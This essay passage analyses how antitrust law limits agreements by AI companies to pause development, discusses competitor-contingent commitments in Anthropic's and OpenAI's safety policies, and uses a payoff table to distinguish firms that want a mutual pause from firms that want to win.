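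If AI companies agreed to slow down, safety might not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem, and left it to Congress to make exceptions. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said they agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless.

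Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A loosely worded waiver could let AI companies cooperate to delay safeguards, as American carmakers allegedly did with emission controls before the Justice Department sued them in 1969. A good waiver would cover specific subjects, such as how to test for dangerous abilities or when to postpone a release that fails the tests. It would exclude discussion of prices and customers, and regulators would receive records of the meetings.

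Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to private agreements about how fast to proceed, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing its test results, admitting independent evaluators, delaying its own models or asking Congress for a law that binds everyone.

### "We cannot" and "we will not unless others do"

A developer that says "we cannot make this model safe" is describing what its engineers know, which outside experts can check, while one that says "we will not stop unless others do" is describing a choice. Every company is able to pause, so the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible does not excuse a company that carries on. Anthropic's revision contains claims of both kinds. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers may be beyond any company acting alone, but Anthropic was able to keep its promise to pause and decided that doing so would be unwise.

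Some companies now state in their policies that their commitments can depend on what competitors do. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to keep its own protections stronger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept when it updated the policy in July. A company that states such a condition is being more honest than one that makes an absolute promise it does not expect to keep. But these clauses also let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards, unless the others set a minimum that they will keep regardless.

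Two companies can both say "we will not stop unless others do" and mean different things by it. Suppose that each company ranks four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Outcome | A company that wants a mutual pause | A company that wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 3 |
| It continues while its rival pauses | 3 | 4 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| It pauses while its rival continues | 1 | 1 |

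If either company expects its rival to continue, it will continue too, because it prefers 2 to 1. An observer therefore can't tell the two companies apart while everyone is racing. If the rival paused, the company that wants a mutual pause would stop as well, because it prefers 4 to 3, but the company that wants to win would keep going to get ahead.

Companies of the first type mainly need a way to check on each other. Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could confirm that nobody is secretly training a more powerful model. Companies that want to win also need a penalty. In this example, if a law lowered the value of continuing alone by two points, to 2, they would rather pause too.

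What a company says about competition is poor evidence of which type it is. Better evidence is whether it names the conditions under which it would stop, lets outsiders verify its conduct before its rivals allow the same, and supports a law that would penalise it for continuing. Altman's promise to admit evaluators meets part of this test if OpenAI carries it out. A company that wants a mutual pause would probably request a waiver, as Anthropic did, but a company that only wanted to slow its rivals might do the same.
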